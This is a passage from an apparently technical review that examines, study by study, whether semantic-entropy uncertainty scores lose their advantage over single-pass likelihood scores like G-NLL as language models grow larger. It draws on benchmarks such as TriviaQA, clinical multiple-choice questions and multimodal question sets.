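Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models that Meta released in 2022, at 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. They asked about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, with ten worked examples in the prompt, and about 8,000 from CoQA. For each question they graded one answer from a beam search and, in the main experiments, drew ten random samples to measure uncertainty. They counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-L score was above 0.3. Rouge-L measures the longest series of words that an answer shares, in the same order, with the reference answer. They also judged 200 of the largest model's answers on each dataset by hand, and the Rouge-L rule matched their judgments 96% of the time on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA.

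On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's AUROC rose steadily with model size, and its lead over the other scores grew. On CoQA, semantic entropy was clearly ahead only at the larger sizes. Its lead over length-normalised predictive entropy was modest even at 30 billion parameters, with an AUROC of 0.828 against 0.802 on TriviaQA and 0.767 against 0.753 on CoQA.

All of these leads are over other sampling-based scores. The closest score to a likelihood baseline is the *margin probability*, reported in an appendix. It is the probability of the best beam-search answer minus that of the second-best, and its AUROC was only 0.54 for the 13-billion-parameter model on CoQA.

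We can infer little about likelihood from that result. An answer with probability 0.45 and a runner-up at 0.40 has the same margin as one with probability 0.10 and a runner-up at 0.05, although the first is far more likely to be right. The runner-up may also be a paraphrase of the top answer. Kuhn and colleagues make both points. Sampling's advantage, as defined earlier, is therefore unknown at all four OPT sizes.

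The OPT models' samples also often differed in meaning, which gives sampling-based methods more variation to measure. On TriviaQA, ten samples from the 30-billion-parameter model contained 1.9 different meanings on average when its answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. The number of meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, whereas Ou and colleagues got only 0.572 from the same count with the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the gap is a reason not to extend the OPT trend to models whose samples usually agree.

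### Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters

Aichberger and colleagues made the comparison that the OPT experiments lack. They tested Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The questions came from TriviaQA (more than 3,000 questions), SVAMP (more than 300 elementary arithmetic problems) and NQ-Open (more than 3,600 Google searches). The models answered each question once with a short phrase and once with a full sentence.

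The researchers always graded the greedy answer, which is also the one G-NLL scored. Five other scores used ten samples: predictive entropy and semantic entropy, each with and without length normalisation, and discrete semantic entropy. For these five, the researchers used held-out questions to choose the best of three temperatures for each question set, while G-NLL had no such tuning step. They graded short answers both by word overlap with the reference (an F1 score above 0.5) and by using Llama-3.1-70B as a judge. They graded full-sentence answers only with the Llama judge.

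The table shows the AUROC of the best of the five sampling-based scores minus that of G-NLL, with each AUROC averaged over the three question sets. An asterisk means G-NLL was significantly better at the 5% level.

| Llama 3.1 model | Short answers, F1 | Short answers, model judge | Full sentences, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base | −0.020* | −0.007 | −0.049* |
| 8B tuned | −0.024* | −0.013 | −0.006 |
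| 70B base | −0.017 | −0.001 | −0.078* |
| 70B tuned | +0.007 | +0.010 | +0.038 |

Sampling is ahead only in the tuned 70-billion-parameter model, which is nearly the reverse of the hypothesis. At 8 billion parameters, G-NLL beats all five sampling-based scores in every column, so sampling has no advantage that could shrink with size. From 8 to 70 billion parameters, the difference between the two approaches shifts in sampling's favour in five of six comparisons, all except full sentences from base models.

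In the tuned models, sampling overtook likelihood because G-NLL's AUROC fell further with size. On short answers graded by F1, G-NLL fell from 0.838 to 0.792 and the best sampling-based score fell from 0.814 to 0.799. On short answers graded by the judge, G-NLL fell from 0.722 to 0.699 while the best sampling-based score stayed at 0.709. On full sentences, G-NLL fell from 0.615 to 0.562 and the best sampling-based score fell from 0.609 to 0.600. In the base models, G-NLL hardly changed with size, so instruction tuning may explain the drop in the tuned models. The results for these two sizes don't support the hypothesis that likelihood scores catch up by improving.

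The largest positive edge behind the reversal, 0.038, is the difference between two AUROCs that each have a standard error of 0.014. If their errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.020, so the edge would be 1.9 standard errors above zero. By the same calculation, the other two positive edges are within about half a standard error of zero. Both scores rank the same answers, so some of the error probably cancels and the actual standard errors may be smaller. The paper's significance marks cover only whether G-NLL beats the best sampling-based score, so they don't show whether these positive edges are significant.

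The hypothesis is about the change in the edge, which is harder to measure than the edge itself because it involves four AUROCs. For the tuned models, the three changes are 0.031, 0.023 and 0.044, or 1.8, 0.6 and 1.7 standard errors, assuming independent errors.

### One sampling score instead of the best of five

Picking the best of five scores also makes sampling look better than it is, because the highest of five noisy AUROCs tends to exceed the true value of the best score. The winning score can also differ between models. For short answers from base models, it was discrete semantic entropy at 8 billion parameters and length-normalised semantic entropy at 70 billion. The next table uses plain semantic entropy throughout.

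| Llama 3.1 model | Short answers, F1 | Short answers, model judge | Full sentences, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base | −0.049 | −0.036 | −0.104 |
| 8B tuned | −0.033 | −0.018 | −0.016 |
| 70B base | −0.027 | −0.005 | −0.091 |
| 70B tuned | −0.002 | +0.004 | +0.006 |

Sampling's lead over likelihood in the large tuned model almost disappears, so "sampling overtakes likelihood" is too strong. But the change with size becomes more consistent. As models grow, both plain and length-normalised semantic entropy gain on likelihood in all six comparisons, with gains of 0.013 to 0.031 for plain semantic entropy.

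As the models grew, plain semantic entropy improved relative to G-NLL in both the base and tuned models, but for different reasons. In the base models, semantic entropy improved, for example from 0.690 to 0.718 on short answers graded by the judge, while G-NLL stayed flat. In the tuned models, both scores got worse, but G-NLL declined more.

Discrete semantic entropy's advantage grows with size in the tuned models but shrinks in the base models, by 0.009, 0.001 and 0.029. It is the only one of the three semantic scores whose advantage shrinks in any comparison, and the only one that uses counts rather than token probabilities. More frequent ties in the larger base model would produce this pattern. But the declines are small enough to be noise, and if ties were the cause, we would expect declines in the tuned models too.

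For full sentences from tuned models, nearly three-quarters of the rise in discrete semantic entropy's average advantage comes from SVAMP, the smallest question set. The advantage rose from −0.031 to +0.066 on SVAMP, a change of 0.097, and by about 0.02 on each of the other two sets. SVAMP has roughly a tenth as many questions as either of them but counts equally in the average. The result for short answers graded by F1 depends less on one set, since the advantage of length-normalised semantic entropy rose on all three.

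Aichberger and colleagues also repeated the experiment with answers from a beam search that kept five candidates, scoring each answer by its own likelihood. On full sentences from tuned models, the best sampling-based score now led at both sizes, not only in the large model as before. Its lead still grew with size, from 0.027 at 8 billion parameters to 0.040 at 70 billion.

A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee a more useful score either. On short answers from the tuned 70-billion-parameter model, G-NLL has a lower AUROC than the best sampling-based score under both grading methods, but it does marginally better when a system refuses to answer the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty. With F1 grading, 82.3% of the remaining answers are right using G-NLL and 81.9% using the sampling-based score. With the model judge, the figures are 84.5% and 84.4%.

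### A weaker likelihood score reverses the result

The choice of single-pass score changes the picture more than any of these variations. The same paper reports AUROCs for the length-normalised likelihood of the greedy answer, which many earlier studies used as their only likelihood baseline. On full sentences, it does far worse than G-NLL. The edges of the best sampling-based score over each are:

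| Llama 3.1 model, full sentences | Edge over G-NLL | Edge over length-normalised likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 8B base | −0.049 | +0.068 |
| 70B base | −0.078 | +0.042 |
| 8B tuned | −0.006 | +0.067 |
| 70B tuned | +0.038 | +0.061 |

Sampling clearly outperforms the length-normalised likelihood score at 8 billion parameters, but its advantage shrinks at 70 billion. This fits the hypothesis, although other comparisons using the same models, questions and samples count against it. The drop is tiny in the tuned models. In the base models, the advantage shrinks because the best sampling-based score fell from an AUROC of 0.600 to 0.571, while length-normalised likelihood stayed near 0.53. Sampling still leads by 0.042 in the larger base model.

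Aichberger and colleagues suggest that length normalisation hurts the likelihood score by diluting the few informative tokens, which should do the most damage in long answers. The results are consistent with this. Normalisation lowers the score's AUROC by 0.023 to 0.120 on full sentences, compared with 0.004 to 0.013 on short answers graded by F1.

The trend that Kuhn and colleagues found in OPT reappears in the base Llama models, which are newer models of the same type, but not in the tuned ones. In the base models, plain semantic entropy trailed length-normalised predictive entropy at 8 billion parameters, by 0.020, 0.024 and 0.010 in the three columns, and led it at 70 billion, by 0.003, 0.009 and 0.024. In the tuned models, semantic entropy's lead grew slightly with size in one column, slipped in another and fell from 0.051 to 0.011 on full sentences. G-NLL, which uses a single generation,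 still beat semantic entropy in every column for the large base model.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3 on questions that invite misconceptions

*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered more sizes, testing Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 at 3, 8 and 70 billion. It is a separate paper from *Semantic Energy*, discussed earlier, which also works from logits. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The sampling-based scores used ten samples at a temperature of 0.5, and the single-pass scores used the greedy answer.

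They graded answers by BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity to the reference, and again with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as judge. The edge of semantic entropy over their single-pass probability score was:

| Model | Graded by BLEURT | Graded by model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.122 | +0.008 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.147 | +0.013 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.169 | +0.012 |
| Llama 3 3B | −0.095 | −0.032 |
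| Llama 3 8B | −0.108 | +0.015 |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.018 | +0.031 |

In neither family does sampling start with a large advantage over likelihood scores that shrinks as models grow. In Llama 3, sampling does best against likelihood scores in the largest model under both gradings. In Llama 2, sampling falls further behind as size increases under BLEURT grading, but is barely ahead at every size under the model judge. In four of the six models, which method is ahead depends on the grading.

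As in Llama 3.1, the single-pass score got worse with size in Llama 3. Its AUROC fell from 0.667 to 0.648 to 0.612 under BLEURT, and from 0.627 to 0.564 to 0.536 under the judge. In Llama 2, its AUROC rose from 7 to 13 billion parameters and then fell slightly. Two research groups have now found that probability scores get worse with size in Llama 3 or 3.1, using different questions and different scores. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but the cause may be how Meta trained those models rather than their size.

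The probability score in this study averages the log-probabilities of the *K* least probable tokens in the answer, which amounts to length-normalised likelihood only when *K* includes every token. For the 13-billion Llama 2 model under BLEURT, the choice of *K* determined whether this score beat semantic entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.537. The probability score's AUROC was 0.499 with one token, 0.684 with 25 and 0.661 with all of them, so semantic entropy's edge was +0.038, −0.147 or −0.124 respectively. The table's entry for this model matches the figure for 25 tokens, the value at which the probability score did best. Only the 13-billion model has results for several values of *K*, so it is unclear whether 25 suits the other sizes equally well.

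TruthfulQA is also unlikely to show an advantage for sampling, because samples tend to agree on misconceptions. Under BLEURT, semantic entropy's AUROCs ranged from 0.492 to 0.629, close to guessing for several of the models. The benchmark has only about 800 questions, so an AUROC near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.02 at best, when half the answers are right. The small advantages under the model judge could therefore easily be chance.

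Ma, Chen and colleagues propose a score that uses the size of the logits and needs only one generation. It beat semantic entropy at all six model sizes under both gradings, though in one case by only 0.005. It isn't a likelihood score, so it isn't used to calculate the edge, but it gives users who give up sampling an alternative to G-NLL.

### Gemma 3 over a hundredfold range of sizes

In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of sizes, running Gemma 3 on TriviaQA at 270 million and at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They computed semantic entropy over five samples at a temperature of 0.7. Its AUROC went up and down as size increased, and they report no clear monotonic trend, so sampling did not get steadily worse in larger models of this family. The study did not include a single-pass likelihood score, so it can't show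 whether semantic entropy's advantage over such scores changes with size.

They also varied the question instead of the random seed. GPT-5-nano wrote five paraphrases of each question, Gemma answered each one greedily, and the researchers computed semantic entropy over the five answers. Ordinary sampling detected errors better than paraphrasing in the 1-billion-parameter model, but paraphrasing was better in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models. In the 27-billion-parameter model, paraphrasing had an AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.636 for ordinary sampling.

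This fits the argument about ties, which are more common with five samples than with ten. If the top meaning has a probability of 0.95, all five samples agree 77% of the time. Rewording the question can shift the model's probabilities and reveal that an answer is unstable. However, paraphrasing doesn't save computation, since it requires five generations as well as writing the paraphrases.

The evidence is shaky in places. According to the main text, an answer was correct if its Rouge-L score was at least 0.3, but according to the appendix, the answer and the reference had to entail each other. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 27-billion-parameter model had AUROCs of 0.334 for paraphrasing and 0.383 for sampling. Both are well below 0.5, so correct answers tended to get higher uncertainty scores than wrong ones. Taparia and colleagues attribute the weak results to confident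 but mistaken reasoning, which would explain an AUROC near 0.5 more easily than one of 0.334. Faulty grading is another possible explanation.

### Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) ran 116 experiments on TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SVAMP and SQuAD. Their eight models range from 1 to 13 billion parameters, but there is little variation in size within each model family. Their method, which borrows mathematics from quantum physics, estimates how sensitive the probability of each sampled answer is to small disturbances. It then pushes the unstable probabilities towards higher entropy and computes an entropy over meanings. They report consistent gains in AUROC over existing methods.

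Vipulanandan and colleagues used two 1-billion-parameter models, Falcon-RW and Llama 3.2, while their 13-billion-parameter models belong to Llama 2. The only size contrast within one generation is between Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, as base models and as chat models. That is less than a doubling, compared with the ninefold gap in Llama 3.1. The study also used *quantised* versions of larger models, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory, so anyone comparing its small and large models would have to check that their numerical precision was the same. The study aimed to show that its method holds up under quantisation and across answer lengths, and the mix of models suits that purpose better than it suits a study of size.

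### What two to five sizes can show

If semantic uncertainty's advantage over likelihood scores were drawn at random for each model, regardless of size, it would still fall steadily from the smallest of $n$ models to the largest with probability $1/n!$. That probability is 1/2 for two sizes, 1/6 for three, 1/24 for four and 1/120 for five. Comparing two sizes can show which model has the larger advantage, but not whether the difference reflects a trend or chance. A steady fall across the four sizes in the OPT experiments would have been fairly convincing if those experiments had included G-NLL.

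Plain semantic entropy's advantage rose in all six Llama 3.1 comparisons, which would be strong evidence if the comparisons were independent. But they involve only four models, two of which are tuned versions of the other two, and two of the table's columns grade the same short answers in different ways. If something unrelated to size made the 70-billion-parameter models unusual, it could affect all six comparisons.

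Results for Llama 3 on TruthfulQA show that comparing only two model sizes can mislead. Under BLEURT, sampling's advantage over likelihood scores was −0.095 at 3 billion parameters, −0.108 at 8 billion and +0.018 at 70 billion, so it fell between the two smaller models and rose between the two larger ones.

These comparisons also become less precise as models improve. AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones, so its error grows when wrong answers become scarce. For short answers from the tuned Llama 3.1 models, graded by the judge, G-NLL's standard error rose from 0.014 at 8 billion parameters to 0.024 at 70 billion. Detecting a change of 0.02 in the semantic score's advantage at two standard errors involves four AUROCs, one for each score at each model size. Each would need a standard error of about 0.005, if their errors were independent. That would take roughly 8 times as many questions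 for the small model and 23 times as many for the large one. Comparing the scores question by question would reduce these numbers, perhaps by a lot.

The most serious gap is in the evidence on small models, which are central to the hypothesis. The smallest model for which these studies compare the two methods has 3 billion parameters, and likelihood was already ahead there, as it was when Ou and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer directly. All of these figures would be consistent with semantic uncertainty having an advantage at 0.5 billion parameters and losing it by 3 billion. Tao and colleagues found weak likelihood scores in the smallest Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, which gives some reason to compare the methods at smaller sizes.

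Developers often train smaller models differently from larger ones, which complicates comparisons across sizes. Many small models learn by *distillation*, in which a model imitates the output probabilities of a larger one instead of learning only from text. Ma, Chen and colleagues warn that distillation removes the information their own score uses from the logits. Their warning doesn't establish how distillation affects ordinary likelihood scores, but a model that copies a larger model's probabilities may also copy some of its confidence. The smallest and largest members of a family can then differ in training method as well as size, and testing more sizes in between wouldn't separate the effects of the two.

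## Benchmarks across many model families

Comparing models of different sizes within one family keeps training roughly constant, but the result may not hold for other families. Benchmarks that cover many families can be used to test whether it does, although their small and large models often differ in developer and training as well as size. The benchmark that comes closest to testing the hypothesis uses clinical questions.

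### Ten open models on clinical questions

*Different Questions, Different Models* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open, instruction-tuned models on 1,810 four-option medical questions. Its 2026 published version is titled *Mind the Gap*. The models range from 3 billion parameters (Llama 3.2) to 70 billion (four models). Two have extra training on medical text, and two are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought for each question. The questions cover six common specialties, such as cardiology, and five less common ones, such as occupational therapy.

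The researchers prompted each model to start with the letter of its chosen option and answer concisely. They computed G-NLL and the average token log-probability from the greedy answer. They computed discrete semantic entropy from ten answers sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and grouped by option letter.

Semantic entropy detected errors best overall, and G-NLL did poorly on most of the models. The 2025 version of the study reports no consistent effect of model size on the quality of uncertainty estimates, but the published version reports that larger models tended to do better. Both versions use the same models and questions and report the same accuracy figures for each specialty. The main change to the comparison is an added score, *confidence elicitation*, for which a model is given its question and answer again and asked how certain it is.

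This added score also showed the clearest improvement with size, which may explain why the two versions disagree.

The direct test would be the edge at each size. The published paper plots the AUROC of G-NLL for all ten models but prints it only for the two reasoning models:

| Model | G-NLL | Average token log-probability | Semantic entropy | Edge over G-NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 0.773 | 0.735 | 0.861 | +0.088 |
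| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.686 | 0.661 | 0.837 | +0.151 |

The edge is larger in the larger model, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. This is weak evidence, because the models come from different developers and made few errors. The comparison used 522 questions (60% of the questions on common specialties), and each model got about 80 of them wrong. Each AUROC therefore has a standard error of about 0.03, and the two edges differ by only about one standard error.

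Testoni and Calixto also trained a small regression to predict errors from the length of the chain of thought, the number of questions it contains and the number of times "Wait" appears in it. This method needs only one generation, but it requires labelled examples for training. Its AUROC was 0.793 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.769 for s1.1-32B. When this score replaces G-NLL as the baseline, the advantage of sampling falls from 0.151 to 0.044 for DeepSeek-R1-70B but barely changes for s1.1-32B, so the advantage is now larger for the smaller model.

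### Semantic entropy did not get worse with size

*Mind the Gap* gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for all ten models in a repeat of the experiment at a temperature of 1. Seven of the models were general-purpose or medical models that form three pairs plus one extra small model:

| Models | Smaller | Larger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.806 | 0.873 | +0.067 |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | 0.665 | 0.708 | +0.043 |
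| Medical models, 8B and 70B | 0.781 | 0.856 | +0.075 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.868 | – | – |

Semantic entropy did better on the larger model in all three pairs, although the medical models are only a loose pair because they come from different developers. Its advantage over G-NLL would shrink from the smaller to the larger Llama 3.1 model only if G-NLL's AUROC rose by more than 0.067. Aichberger and colleagues found that G-NLL's AUROC fell from the smaller to the larger tuned version of these models, but on trivia and arithmetic questions.

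The 3-billion-parameter Llama model is the exception, with an AUROC well above the 8-billion model's and about equal to the 70-billion model's. At the lower temperature used in the main experiment, it had the highest AUROC of all ten models, significantly above the runner-up, s1.1-32B. It was also one of the least accurate, getting about half of the answers right on the common specialties.

The published paper suggests that the small model is reliably uncertain on questions it can't answer, while some larger models are overconfident in their few errors. This is plausible, because a model that can answer more questions guesses less often, so confident mistakes make up a larger share of its errors. But if this fully explained the results, semantic entropy should have performed worst on the 70-billion-parameter models, and it did not.

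Differences between families are larger than any of these changes with size. Among the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, AUROC ranges from 0.665 to 0.806. The four models with 70 billion parameters average 0.871, and the four with 8 billion or fewer average 0.780, a gap of 0.091. Excluding Mistral 7B reduces the gap to 0.053, so this one weak model accounts for about two-fifths of the apparent effect of size.

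### Reshuffled options and long answers

Sampling may have done so well in the clinical experiment partly because Testoni and Calixto reshuffled the four options before drawing each sample. Semantic entropy therefore measures the model's sensitivity to option order, which a single greedy answer can't reveal, as well as random variation in its answers.

An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions and always gives them. On the rest, it picks whichever option comes first, with complete confidence, and gets a quarter right by luck. If the order is fixed, all ten samples agree on every question, so both semantic entropy and likelihood have an AUROC of 0.5. If the order changes with every sample, the samples still agree on the known questions but scatter over the four options on the others. Semantic entropy is then higher for every wrong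 answer than for any known one, but it can't separate wrong answers from lucky ones, so its AUROC is 0.9. The likelihood of a single answer still has an AUROC of 0.5, so reshuffling alone gives semantic entropy an advantage of 0.4.

Real models are less extreme, but small ones may well depend more on the order of the options. If so, reshuffling would make sampling look especially useful for small models. The bias could instead favor sampling in larger models. Taparia and colleagues found that rewording the question helped most with the larger Gemma models they tested, whose ordinary samples were less informative.

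The likelihood scores were also at a disadvantage because they covered the entire written answer, while semantic entropy used only the chosen letter. The extra words can reverse the ranking. Suppose a model gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.9 and then writes 40 more tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. G-NLL is 4.32, of which only 0.11 comes from the letter. On another question, the model gives its letter a probability of 0.5 and writes 20 more tokens, each at 0.9. G-NLL is 2.80, so the more doubtful choice looks more certain because the answer is shorter.

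Testoni and Calixto noticed a version of this problem. For models with a chain of thought, they computed likelihood only over the final answer, because preliminary tests showed that this gave more reliable estimates. They could have used only the letter at the start of the answer, where the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D form a complete distribution over the possible choices. Ten samples with the options in a fixed order would give only a noisy estimate of that distribution. Averaging the letter probabilities over several orders would give the likelihood score the same information about option order that the samples have.

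In the clinical results, semantic entropy with reshuffled options beats the likelihood of a long answer. It is less clear whether sampling itself provides the advantage, or whether the advantage would change with model size in a fairer comparison.

### Three GPT models and one suspicious specialty

An appendix to *Mind the Gap* adds three OpenAI models: GPT-4.1, its smaller version GPT-4.1-mini, and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers tested them only with semantic entropy, so the results can show whether sampling got worse in the larger model but not whether it kept its advantage over likelihood. The mean AUROC across ten of the eleven specialties was 0.81 for GPT-4.1 and 0.75 for each of the smaller models. AUROC was higher for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4.1-mini in eight of the ten.

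Many of these figures are imprecise because the models made so few errors. In clinical psychology, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.95, but it got only six or seven of the 106 questions wrong. The paper calls the GPT models surprisingly poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, sometimes worse than smaller open models.

The averages above leave out speech-language pathology, where every model did little better than guessing on four-option questions. The ten open models got between 27% and 35% right, and GPT-4.1 got 31%, with an AUROC of 0.50. The answer key may be at fault, since a 3-billion-parameter model and GPT-4.1 did about equally badly, but this explanation isn't in the paper.

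A faulty answer key would distort a comparison across model sizes. Based on the accuracy figures, speech-language pathology questions account for about 12% of all errors by the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and about 24% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. No uncertainty score can detect a correct answer that the key marks wrong, so these questions would lower the larger model's AUROC more.

The calibration figures for the GPT models also have a problem. For GPT-4.1 on speech-language pathology, the paper gives 0.016 as the average of expected calibration error and the Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome), which is impossible under the usual definitions. With 31% of answers right, always reporting 31% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.215, and a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.50 can't do much better. The AUROCs may still be correct, but they deserve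 some caution.

### A small average advantage in 2024

An earlier comparison found little benefit from sampling. *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Xiong, Santilli et al., 2024), a workshop paper from Apple, tested six models on six datasets with two ways of prompting. In more than 65% of settings, methods that use several samples improved AUROC by at most 0.02 over methods that use one. The multi-sample methods had a clear advantage only on factual knowledge questions.

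The headline figure pools all six models, so it is consistent with very different effects of model size. Six models, six datasets and two prompts make 72 settings. If sampling had a clear advantage on only two datasets, but with every model, that would account for 24 settings and leave 67% with little or no advantage. The figure would also be 67% if sampling had a clear advantage on every dataset, but only with the two smallest models. The hypothesis that the advantage shrinks as models grow predicts the second pattern. The finding about factual questions points towards the first, because it ties the advantage to the kind of question.

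Xiong and colleagues also found that the scores of different methods were only moderately correlated, even when their overall performance was similar. Samples can add information even when they are no better than likelihood on their own. Suppose likelihood flags half of a model's wrong answers, samples flag the other half, and neither flags any right answers. Each score has an AUROC of 0.75, so the edge is zero. Together they flag every wrong answer and no right ones, so the combined score has an AUROC of 1.

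The combination doesn't have to include samples. Xiong and colleagues found that a simple combination of features from a single answer matched or beat the best existing methods.

*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, a more recent review, compared semantic entropy with sequence likelihood on factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of Google searches. It tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using ten samples at a temperature of 1 for semantic entropy. No type of score was best for both ranking and calibration. The two models are nearly the same size, so the comparison can't show a trend with size, but it suggests that sampling has no general advantage even at 7 or 8 billion parameters.

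### Twelve models that answer questions about images

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) has the most regular range of model sizes of these benchmarks. It tests two generations each of InternVL and QwenVL, which take images as well as text. Each generation has a small model with 2 billion parameters, a medium one with 7 or 8 billion, and a large one with 26 to 72 billion. Each size group therefore has four models, from two developers.

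The models answered 3,060 short questions (most of them multiple-choice), 200 questions that required a full sentence, and 278 that invited a long answer. They generated each answer at a temperature of 0.1. The next table shows AUROCs averaged over the twelve models. *Maximum token entropy* is the entropy of the next-token distribution at the point in the answer where the model is least certain. *P(true)* is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true or false. *Kernel language entropy* resembles semantic entropy but uses degrees of similarity between samples instead of strict groups.

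| Score | Short answers | Full sentences | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(true) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

On short answers, whether sampling has an advantage depends on the temperature used to compute token entropy. Semantic entropy leads by 0.11 when token entropy comes from the original answer at a temperature of 0.1, but trails by 0.02 when token entropy comes from a second answer at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 changes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.98 and 0.02. A study that computes token probabilities at 0.1 and draws samples at 1 will therefore overstate the advantage of sampling.

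The second answer in this experiment must be generated separately, because changing any token affects the distributions that follow. This is still far less work than generating ten samples. G-NLL needs no second generation, since greedy decoding picks the same tokens at any temperature and the same pass gives their probabilities at a temperature of 1.

Short answers also produced the tied scores that theory predicts. In multiple-choice questions, the ten samples fell into 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, compared with 5.2 to 5.6 for free-form answers. Seifi and colleagues note that models often repeated the same short answer even at a temperature of 1, so semantic entropy fell to zero. Samples could differ more when answers were long, and there semantic entropy led token entropy by 0.15.

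### The large models that overtook sampling

The multimodal benchmark has the clearest case of a score that takes less compute overtaking sampling-based scores as models grow. On long answers from the four largest models, P(true) had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy, the best sampling-based score on long answers overall. Seifi and colleagues conclude that semantic methods have an advantage on long answers only in small and medium models.

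Kernel language entropy averages 0.74 over all twelve models and 0.72 over the four largest, so it must average about 0.75 over the other eight. By the same calculation, P(true) averages about 0.70 over those eight, compared with 0.76 over the four largest. Sampling therefore leads P(true) by about 0.05 on the eight smaller models but trails it by about 0.04 on the four largest. About two-thirds of this change comes from P(true) improving and the rest from kernel language entropy declining, although rounding makes the split approximate.

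This resembles the hypothesis, except that P(true) is the probability of a judgement about the answer, whereas G-NLL uses the probability of the answer itself. This matters because a model can be good at recognising its mistakes even if the likelihood of a long answer mostly reflects its wording. Unlike the version Farquhar and colleagues used, this version of P(true) shows the model only one answer, so it needs just one extra pass, and the improvement can't come from seeing samples.

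Token entropy, which is closer to a likelihood score, probably has not caught up on long answers in the same way. At a temperature of 1, maximum token entropy averages 0.57 across all twelve models. To match kernel language entropy's 0.72 in the four largest models, it would have to average about 0.50 in the other eight, which is no better than guessing.

The evidence on long answers is also thin. Only 60 of the 278 questions come from a separate long-answer benchmark. The other 218 come from the short-answer set, with an instruction to give a complete response. All twelve models answered the same questions, so any peculiarity in them would affect every model. Images may matter too, because a model can misread a picture in ways that have no equivalent in trivia questions.

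### Answer length and size

The multimodal results separate the effect of the task from that of model size more cleanly than the other benchmarks, because the same twelve models answered every question. At a temperature of 1, semantic entropy's advantage over token entropy rises from −0.02 on short answers to +0.15 on long ones. This 0.17 change is about four times the largest change that Aichberger and colleagues found for the best sampling-based score between Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The comparison is rough because token entropy isn't G-NLL, but a difference in answer length could easily matter more than a difference in model size.

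Answer length may also explain the sharpest disagreement between the benchmarks. In the clinical study, sampling clearly beat likelihood on multiple-choice questions, but in the multimodal study, token entropy at a temperature of 1 matched sampling on a set of mostly multiple-choice questions. The clinical models wrote an explanation after the letter, and the likelihood score included that explanation, while the multimodal models gave short answers. This difference, together with the reshuffled options, is more likely to explain the disagreement than model size, since both studies range from 2 or 3 billion parameters to about 70 billion.

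The disagreement over factual questions is harder to resolve. Sampling had a clear advantage on these questions in the Apple comparison, but G-NLL beat every sampling-based score on average for three of the four Llama 3.1 models, on question sets that were mostly trivia and search queries. The different single-pass baselines or the way each study graded answers could explain this. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) warns that response length can bias the grading and the uncertainty score together.

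Seifi and colleagues found that the choice of score mattered more than the choice of model. Average AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 across scores, but only from 0.67 to 0.75 across the twelve models. However, the model averages combine P(true), token entropy and kernel language entropy, so they can hide a change in which score works best as models grow. On long answers, P(true) and kernel language entropy did move in opposite directions as model size increased.

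## Commercial, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Most of the evidence so far comes from open models that researchers ran themselves. Many people use commercial models, which developers tune heavily and which increasingly reason at length before answering. Tuning and reasoning could each change what sampling adds to a likelihood score, whatever the model's size.

### GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, compared many uncertainty quantification (UQ) scores on two OpenAI and two Google models. They used five sets of 1,000 short-answer questions: BigMath and OpenR1-Math for mathematics, DROP for reading comprehension, HotpotQA for questions that combine several facts, and SimpleQA for single facts. They also used 1,052 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A Gemini model graded the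 short answers, and its grades matched those of two human annotators 99% and 96% of the time on a sample of 400.

Their likelihood score is the sequence probability of one answer. Their semantic entropy is the discrete kind, computed from that answer and ten more samples. For code, they grouped programs by function instead of meaning: a language model judged whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. The AUROCs for the OpenAI models were:

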